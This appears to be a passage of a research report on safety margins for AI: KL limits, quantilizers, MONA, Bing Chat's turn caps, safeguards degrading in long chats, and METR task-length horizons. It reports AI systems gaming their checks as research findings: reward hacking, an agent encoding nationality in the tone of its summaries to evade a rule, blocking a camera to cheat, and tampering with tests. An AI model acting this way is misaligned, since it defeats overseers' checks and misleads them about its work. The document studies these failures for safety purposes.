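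Two of their results complicate the use of KL as a safety limit. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, so a limit that suits one method is wrong for the other. The KL penalty also did not improve the gold reward that a model reached at a given KL distance. It worked like stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings.

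These models were small by today's standards, and the gold reward was itself a model. The researchers also advised caution in extrapolating, because the curves might break down once systems could deliberately manipulate whatever scores them. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model.

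*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also accounts for the amount of training data. Performance grows roughly with the square root of either the KL budget or log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Once the KL budget passes a point set by the amount of data, a larger budget brings no further gain. Squaring the amount of data, for example from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million, doubles log M but improves performance only about 1.4 times.

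### Finding the peak

To stop at α/2β, a developer has to know α and β, which requires measuring true quality. Developers use the imperfect score because true quality is hard to measure. Khalaf and colleagues offer a compromise, an algorithm called HedgeTune. The developer measures the true quality of a sample of answers once, perhaps with a better but slower reward model, and HedgeTune uses those measurements to calculate where to stop.

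One test used a score designed to be misleading for the top 5% of 60,000 answers and accurate for the rest. The performance of ordinary best-of-n sampling began to fall at an n of about 50. A softer version, which chooses among the n answers at random but favours high scores, achieved about 10% more true reward after tuning. In tests with trained reward models, some scores were so misleading that it was best not to optimise at all.

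HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose an answer is good if its score falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and worthless otherwise. The chance that best-of-n sampling picks a good answer is 40% when n is 1, 60% when n is 3, 1% when n is 50, and 63% when n is 10,000, so it has more than one turning point. Real scores may seldom behave like this, but a developer who finds one peak can't be sure it is the only one.

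Another approach is to change how the system scores its candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested best-of-n sampling on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With ordinary scoring, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew. With a form of pessimistic scoring, which assumes the worse where there is little evidence, accuracy kept improving.

### When the score can be wildly wrong

Kwa and colleagues asked whether a KL limit can guarantee a good result when the reward model makes mistakes. They wrote the score as true value plus error and found that the answer depends on how common very large errors are. Extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one, such as that of stock market returns.

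Suppose a model wants to raise its average score by 10 through errors alone. It can produce answers with an error of 100 a tenth of the time, or answers with an error of 1,000 one time in a hundred, and so on. The cost in KL depends on how rare those answers were to begin with. Take a heavy tail in which the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, and a light one in which it is e^(−t):

| Size of error | How often the model produces it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
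|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When errors in the score are heavy-tailed, the model can gain the same average score with almost no KL divergence by making its hacks rarer and more extreme. The score can then grow without limit while true value stays where it started, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit.

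The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would score far too highly. Using the best text they found in 1% of answers would have required 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about large errors in those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of all possible text. The assumption of independence is harder to defend, because the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured should not happen with light-tailed, independent errors. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad ones.

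A developer can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the score, but if the system's real goal has extreme values, the capped score can't distinguish between them. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would treat a ruinous loss the same as a merely large one.

The quantilizer's bound on harm holds for any distribution of scores, but the quantilizer may stop being useful when the errors in those scores have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues also studied a system that picks at random among all actions scoring above a threshold, which amounts to a quantilizer. If the errors have a much heavier tail than true value and are independent of it, raising the threshold far enough leaves true value no better than the base's average. A very small q would then allow more harm without any benefit.

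### An imitation of a trusted person

Everything so far assumes that the base is trustworthy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that the base is usually a model's imitation of people, and staying close to the imitation doesn't guarantee staying close to the people. Even if a person would never take a certain harmful action, a limited record of their behaviour can't rule it out, so a model trained on that record might give the action a probability of one in 10,000. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 could then take it one time in 100.

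More data helps surprisingly little in the formal model, which uses an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program and gives more weight to short ones. One program behaves like the trusted person for ever, while another does so only until something happens for the first time, and then maximises reward. Both fit the past equally well, so the predictor has to give the second some probability. The KL penalty for switching to the second program is limited by how much longer that program is, regardless of the amount of data. No real model works this way, but new situations keep arising even for self-driving cars with enormous datasets.

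To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in conversations, using the language model Mixtral as both the student and the base model. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a KL budget of 20 nats for a whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. With 10 nats, this happened less reliably. The agent used most of the budget to start the silence, because after a few empty exchanges the base model already gave further silence a high probability.

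A budget of 10 nats can make a one-in-22,000 event certain. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student, so the agent had probably strayed further from real teachers than from the imitation. Another model, comparing transcripts, rated the untrained base better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. Lengthening conversations on the same total budget did not make silence less frequent, so developers should set a limit for the whole conversation rather than for each token.

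The proposed solution is a pessimistic imitator. It considers several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 5%, 2% and zero, the imitator rules it out. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the system asks a person for help. If one of the plausible models is right, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the real person. But nobody has found a practical way to build the imitator.

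### Shortening the planning horizon

Another possible limit is on how many steps ahead training rewards a system for planning, since the disaster described earlier needed three actions in a row. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, develops this idea. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later, even when nobody understands why. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer beforehand.

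They compared the two methods on three tasks:

- **Programming.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Loan decisions.** A model summarised applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them from the summary. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. The MONA agent did not, and scored about as well as was possible without it.
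- **Moving boxes.** An agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game after one box. With ordinary training it learned to block the camera and push in a second box. With MONA it did not.

In the box task, a longer horizon led to more hacking, but when the overseer's forecasts were poor, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. The safe setting therefore depends on how good the overseer is. The overseer must also judge plans before seeing their results. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on how a simulated decision turned out, the hidden use of nationality returned.

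MONA has no equivalent of the 1/q bound. It removes the incentive for hacks that take several steps, but an agent can still cheat in a single step, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test answers. It also gives up good strategies that people would not recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts thought was a blunder but that proved brilliant, and a MONA agent would have struggled to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring for them.

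The clearest figures on lost performance come from the box task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original team's published data, that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of games and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of games. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a trained model, which is closer to what a developer would have. The best agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of games. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so much of the loss may come from short training. The short training also makes the absence of cheating weak evidence that the trained overseer is safe, because an agent that has barely learned to push one box into a hole may not have had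 time to discover the camera trick.

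## Caps on conversation and context length

A developer can limit the length of a conversation with only a counter, whereas MONA, which limits how far ahead an AI agent learns to plan, requires a special training method. Microsoft capped conversations with its Bing chatbot in February 2023. It chose the first limits within days, raised them eight times in less than four months, and published very little evidence for any of them.

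### Five turns, then thirty

Early that month Microsoft gave a group of testers access to Bing Chat, which combined web search with a language model from OpenAI. Some long conversations went badly. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) describes how the chatbot called the reporter Matt O'Brien ugly and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. In a chat with Kevin Roose of the New York Times, it wrote that it loved him and that he did not really love his spouse. When Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake, the chatbot listed things to consider, then went back to writing about love.

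After the first week, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that the trouble came in sessions of 15 or more questions. It suspected that a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the person writing to it.

On 17 February Microsoft limited testers to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After the fifth turn the user had to clear the chat and start a new topic. In the announcement, another post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said that the "vast majority" of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. These figures show how few people the cap would inconvenience, but not how often chats went wrong after 5, 10 or 20 turns.

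Four days later, in *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft attributed the trouble to "a handful of cases" that internal testing would not typically find. Many users wanted longer chats back, so Microsoft began to raise the limits. Executives announced most of the later increases on Twitter, and the technology site Neowin reported them, beginning with *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) covers the increase of 8 March, and Microsoft described the last one in its *Bing Preview Release Notes*.

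| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Reason or evidence given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Most users needed no more than 5 turns | Microsoft |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Users wanted longer chats, and this would cover most people's daily use | Microsoft |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | No data | Neowin |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 | No data | Neowin |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 | No data | Neowin |
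| 8 March | 10 | 120 | "Steady progress with quality of experience" | Digital Trends |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 | No data | Neowin |
| 26 March | 20 | 200 | A weekend trial "to see how things go" | Neowin |
| June | 30 | 300 | Users' feedback, in general terms | Microsoft |

If trouble began at 15 turns, the first cap left a safety factor of 3. By 13 March the factor had fallen to 1, and by June a chat could run to twice the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble. Users could also continue old chats that had hit an earlier cap.

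Raising the limit may not have used up Microsoft's margin, because the chatbot was changing too. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's web services, described a new version of the chatbot's standing instructions as a prerequisite for longer sessions. But none of the announcements gave a new length at which trouble began, so outsiders could not tell whether Microsoft was raising the limit because the chatbot could now handle longer sessions or because users had complained.

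### How good an estimate was fifteen?

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, suggested that one odd conversation might have gone wrong because it was so long. But in another hostile exchange, about the film *Avatar*, the chatbot seems to have turned argumentative almost immediately, as soon as it had given a false answer (My Modern Met, 2023), so a five-turn cap would have done little to prevent it.

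Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the bad conversations were "literally a handful of examples" in a preview that had reached about a million testers. For judging a length cap, the rate of bad conversations among long chats matters more than the overall number. If 1% of chats are long and all the bad ones are among them, a long chat is a hundred times as risky as the average one. A cap can then remove most of the risk while affecting very few users, which is probably the best argument for Microsoft's cap.

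*The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's document on its safety measures, explains its cap on conversation length as a remedy for "conversational drift". It also describes an automated test in which one program plays the user in simulated conversations and GPT-4 labels the harmful ones. Such a test could show how harm varies with the number of turns, but the document gives no results of this kind.

Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reports that the low cap also made the chatbot useless for jobs such as coding and formatting text. By September 2023 the cap had largely lost its original purpose. OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023) reports that when some users asked for 40 or 50 turns to work on research papers, Parakhin replied that "nobody hits 30". He described the limit as mostly a way to slow down bots and remind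 people to start a new chat when they changed the subject.

Microsoft later renamed the product Copilot and dropped the free version's limit of 300 chats a day, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit*. In April 2024 Microsoft removed the limits on daily chats and turns per conversation for business customers. The main limit on a conversation now is how much text the model can take in. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, could already accept about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. At 300 words a turn, that is enough for 2,500 turns, 500 times Bing's first cap.

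### Is length itself a stress?

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), the best-known experiment on long conversations, found a large effect, but mostly not from length. The researchers split the complete instructions for each of 600 tasks into pieces. One task was a school mathematics problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and who wants 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready. A second language model, playing the user, gives his speed, the target and the melting rate in later turns, at most one per turn.

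The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each task, in more than 200,000 conversations. When the instruction came in pieces over several messages, average scores were 39% lower than when the model got it all at once. GPT-4.1 wrote correct database queries 93% of the time from a full instruction and 46% of the time from pieces. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message as a bulleted list, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording accounted for little of the drop.

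Laban and Hayashi measured ability and consistency separately. They defined ability as the 90th percentile of a model's scores over repeated runs of the same task, which reflects its better runs, and inconsistency as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16%, while the gap grew by 112%, to about 50 points out of 100, so the models could often still do the task but were much less reliable.

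In structural engineering terms, this is mainly a rise in scatter, which a safety factor doesn't show. Stronger models were not much steadier than weak ones in these conversations. Minimising the randomness in how a model picks its words didn't solve the problem either. It shrank GPT-4o's gap on full instructions from 18 points to 3, but the gap stayed at around 30 when the instructions came in pieces. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full answer too early, and then build on their own wrong guesses.

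Two results count against length as the cause. In a smaller experiment, the researchers split 31 instructions into between two and eight pieces. The models became unreliable with only two pieces, and further splitting made no major difference. The main experiment also included one task with a long context, summarising about twenty documents totalling tens of thousands of tokens. The 13 models that attempted it lost about 40% of their score on average, about as much as on the short tasks. A cap of five turns, or even two, would not have prevented this kind of failure.

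Starting a new chat might help. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59% when it received the instruction in pieces. Restating everything in a final message in the same chat raised the score to 77%, while putting all the pieces in the first message of a new chat raised it to 91%. A reminder therefore only partly undid the harm from the old conversation, which supports Microsoft's decision to make users clear the chat. But the simulated user restated every detail, and a real person who has just lost a chat would probably leave some out.

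In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this diagnosis. They attribute the loss in performance to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and report a method that greatly reduces the loss across a range of models. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, since Laban and Hayashi also found only a small loss of ability. If Liu and colleagues are right, developers should improve how models interpret users rather than limit the length of chats.

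The models in the 2025 experiment are now old, but at least some newer models still had trouble with length. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs of work, which also matters for limits on the length of agents' tasks. A model that OpenAI trained specifically to remember instructions followed them for longer. Training can evidently reduce the effect, so any cap based on a measured length would need a new measurement for each model.

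### Safeguards that weaken

In August 2025, Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls 'Degrade,' As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reports that a company spokesperson acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and said that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Information Age quotes an example from OpenAI's post, in which ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its rules. The example does not specify how many messages.

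OpenAI did not respond with a cap on length, though ChatGPT already showed reminders to take a break during long sessions. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the company announced that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that reasons for longer before it answers. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that the system makes this choice message by message. The content of a message triggers the safeguard, regardless of how long the conversation has run.

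OpenAI has since reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* cites the company's figure of over 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

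The last two sets of figures cannot come from the same test, because a score of 95% has no room to improve by half. OpenAI designed the 2026 test around especially hard cases, and the improvement is difficult to interpret without a starting score. Improving by half could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would remove a third of the failures, or from 60% to 90%, which would remove three-quarters. Neither test measures the failure rate in ordinary use or how that rate changes as a conversation gets longer.

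### Limits for young users

In its 2025 announcement, OpenAI also promised parental controls. Parents of teenagers can link accounts, switch off ChatGPT's memory and chat history, and be notified if the system detects acute distress. None of these controls limits the length of a conversation.

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, went much further. In late 2025 it limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, and within weeks it stopped offering them open-ended chat altogether. Since January 2026, California's milder law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has required operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are not talking to a person.

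At one exchange a minute, three hours is 180 turns, twelve times the length at which Bing's testers ran into trouble. The three-hour reminder may help a teenager who is spending too long with a chatbot, but it would come far too late if the chatbot's safeguards fail after 50 messages. It also doesn't end the conversation or remove anything from its context.

### What a fresh start resets

Longer conversations carry more risk even if the safeguards never weaken, because they contain more replies. Suppose each reply in a dangerous conversation has an independent 95% chance of being safe. The chance of at least one unsafe reply is then 23% over 5 turns and 79% over 30. Six chats of 5 turns each also contain 30 replies, so the total risk is the same 79%. A cap reduces the risk only if starting a new chat restores weakened safeguards, or if the person stops when interrupted.

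Microsoft cleared the context to avoid confusing its model, but doing so can also hide a danger. OpenAI found that a request may look innocent without the subtle signs of harmful intent in an earlier conversation. Since 2026, ChatGPT has therefore carried short "safety summaries" from earlier chats into later ones when there is a serious concern, so that it can recognise a person at risk. In more than 4,000 evaluations, these summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for accuracy.

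Some attacks on a model's safeguards become more effective as the context gets longer. Developers have considered shortening the context but decided the drawbacks for users were too great.

A length cap is easy to enforce, and anyone can check whether it works as announced. It made sense for Bing in February 2023, when Microsoft had a chatbot producing bad replies, no ready fix, and data suggesting that few people would miss the longer chats. It is much weaker as a lasting safety margin. To choose the right limit, a developer would have to measure how often replies fail at the fifth, fiftieth and five-hundredth turns, then repeat the test after a restart. If the failure rate hardly rises with length, or a restart doesn't bring it back down, the cap mostly limits how much people use the system and does little to make it safer.

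## Capping the length of tasks given to AI agents

Microsoft never published how its Bing chatbot's failure rate changed over the course of a conversation. For AI agents, which can work through many steps on a single instruction, the research non-profit METR has measured how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A company could use METR's results as electronics engineers use a derating table, and give its agents only tasks short enough that they almost always succeed. The maximum task length is easy to calculate, but it depends heavily on which curve the company fits to the data.

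### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To measure human times, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity who average about five years' experience, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long.

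By 2026 METR had 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts at each. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of these tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

Each agent then attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to them:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

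Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and α and β are constants for that agent. Each doubling of t lowers the log odds of success by β. The 50% horizon is the task length at which success and failure are equally likely, and the 80% horizon is the length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The two horizons are about two and a half doublings apart, which makes β about 0.56. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts GPT-5's odds of success by a little over 40%.

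### Where the tasks run out

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, reached about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later and reached about twelve hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the twelve-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. A test cannot locate a model's limit without enough tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the data were also thin in the middle of the range, with only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that decided the results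 for 2025.

In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on one difficult task, which was to speed up the training of a small language model.

METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human completion times in the new results are estimates, and the models did much worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked the models to design evaluations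 that its staff could use, and the staff found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

### A derating curve for agents

A company that wants its agents to succeed 99 times in 100 needs to know how much shorter than the 50% horizon its tasks should be. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple rule. In every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need, the agent has the same chance of failing. If T50 is its 50% horizon, its chance of success on a task of length t is

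P(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

An agent's success rate halves with each fixed increase in task length, just as a radioactive sample halves over each half-life. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. This pattern makes sense if a task is a chain of steps and one bad step can ruin the whole task.

Turning the formula around gives the longest task allowed for a required success rate p:

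t = T50 × log₂(1/p)

The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could do three-hour tasks at 80% reliability, but only nine-minute tasks, approximately, at 99%. At 99%, this company would give up more than 98% of the task length, whereas a satellite designer who follows the derating tables typically gives up 40% or 50% of a capacitor's rated voltage.

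The derating law based on a constant hazard doesn't quite match the measurements. For GPT-5 it predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas the law predicts they would be about three times shorter.

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull distribution to METR's data. This adds an exponent k:

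P(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

When k is 1, the risk of failure per minute is constant, and when k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Agents therefore do better than Ord's first rule predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter tasks, which are the only ones a safety cap would allow.

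For an agent with a ten-hour horizon, the three curves give very different caps:

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | METR's logistic curve, if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 2 hours | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 47 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 3 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 12 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

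Nobody could apply a cap of 0.7 seconds. The data also don't settle which curve is right, since Hamilton found that METR's logistic curve fits only slightly better than the Weibull. Ord mentions a case where the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one, and calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If the scoring program is broken for one task in fifty, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

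### Length is only part of the difficulty

The falling hazard could reflect a mixture of tasks rather than agents getting steadier as they work. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of two kinds of task, each with a constant hazard. Its 50% horizon is one hour for the first kind and sixteen hours for the second. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon would be about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes. The ratio between them is 4.5, close to what METR found.

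Setting one cap for a mixture of two kinds of task is a mistake, similar to averaging two ways a capacitor can fail. For 99% success on the mixture, the cap would be about a minute and a half. But the agent could safely take tasks of the second kind lasting up to 14 minutes, and tasks of the first kind lasting only up to 52 seconds. A company that knows which kind of task it has would do better to set a separate cap for each.

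METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that real tasks do differ this much. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and succeeded only some of the time at the rest.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI changes with the time it takes a human, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. They found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Cutting a cap from 30 minutes to 2 might therefore gain very little reliability. The nine-minute cap from Ord's first rule is within that range.

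Data from real work show the same unevenness. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on the company's own research. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four human hours without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of task length, doubling the length would square the chance of success, so the October rate should have fallen from 46% to about 21% for the longer tasks, rather than 35%. The kind of work mattered more than the length. The agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing the software that serves models to users.

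METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks. Anthropic found that 14% of sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, were for planning or exploring, and 13% produced analysis or prose. A program often can't check the results of such work.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the horizon for real work at 80% success at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long.

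Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, because Naam estimated these models' horizons from an index of other benchmarks rather than from direct METR measurements. Some tasks that employees hand over may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. But even a gap one-tenth as large would make a cap taken from METR's chart three or four times too long for real work. To set a cap, a company would need to time its own tasks and count the agents' failures on them.

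### Cutting a long job into pieces

A company that caps the length of its agents' tasks still has to get long jobs done. If it splits a ten-hour job into 69 pieces of just under nine minutes each, and the agent has a 99% chance of succeeding at each piece, the chance that it gets them all right is 0.99⁶⁹, or 50%. This is the same as its chance of finishing the job in one go.

The improvement comes from checking the pieces. If a reviewer catches nine failures out of ten and the agent redoes those pieces properly, about one piece in a thousand has an unnoticed failure, and the whole job succeeds about 93% of the time. At two minutes per check, the reviewer spends more than two hours checking. Doctors do similar checks in the first stage of a Utah pilot of AI prescribing.

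Many jobs are hard to divide into short tasks. METR tries to choose long tasks that can't be trivially split, such as debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes a new fault. A reviewer who sees nine minutes of that work may not be able to tell whether it is making progress.

Improvements in models also create pressure to raise the cap. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year. Under a constant hazard, a company that kept its nine-minute cap would see its failure rate fall from 1% to 0.1%. It could instead raise the cap to almost an hour and a half and keep its success rate at 99%, much as a reactor's operator applies to run at higher power after installing a better meter. The failure rate per task would be unchanged, but each failure could follow ten times as much unchecked work.

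### How long agents run in practice

In a 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that only 0.1% of turns in Claude Code lasted more than about 42 minutes. A turn is the time an agent works before handing back to the user. The median turn was much shorter. By then, METR's task-length estimate for one of Anthropic's models was nearly five hours, about seven times the 42 minutes.

The five hours are a person's working time and the 42 minutes are the agent's running time, so dividing one by the other does not give a safety factor of 7. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks the agents complete. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would do three and a half hours of human work in 42 minutes, which would close most of the gap. Anthropic also warned against comparing the figures directly, because METR tests agents without human interaction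 or real consequences, whereas Claude Code stops to ask questions and users interrupt it.

Whatever gap remains is mostly a matter of habit, and habits can change quickly. No rule limits users to 42 minutes, and many may not have had a longer task to give. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports on the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, during the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. The B-47 bomber lost part of its margin in a similar way, as its crews loaded it more heavily and flew it differently.

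### Token budgets

To enforce a cap on task length, someone has to estimate beforehand how long the task would take a person. A token limit is easier to enforce because a program can count tokens and stop the agent when it reaches the limit.

METR sets token and time limits for its tests, then checks whether the model had enough tokens. If the budget is too small, the test understates what the agent could do with a larger one, which is a failure of elicitation. For the same reason, a company that runs its agents on a tighter budget than METR's can't read their success rate off METR's curve, and would have to repeat the tests with its own limit.

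A token budget can also stop an agent partway through its work, perhaps with half of a customer database moved to a new server, whereas a short task ends at a point somebody chose. A fixed budget becomes less restrictive as models improve, because an agent that needs fewer steps can do more with the same number of tokens. METR attributes much of agents' speed to their taking fewer actions than people, often writing a program in one attempt instead of building it up by trial and error.

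A token budget is most useful against an agent that is stuck and keeps trying, because it caps the cost. It does little against an agent that does something harmful early on, because deleting a folder, for example, takes very few tokens.

### Failing at a task and doing harm

Time horizons predict whether an agent will complete its task, but not how much harm a failure would do. METR counts a program that doesn't run and one that erases the user's files equally as failures. Most failures only waste time. An agent can also do harm while appearing to succeed, for example by tampering with the test that checks its work. METR looks for such cheating and has people review suspicious runs, but it does this to correct the score, so the resulting time horizon doesn't show how often the agent cheated.

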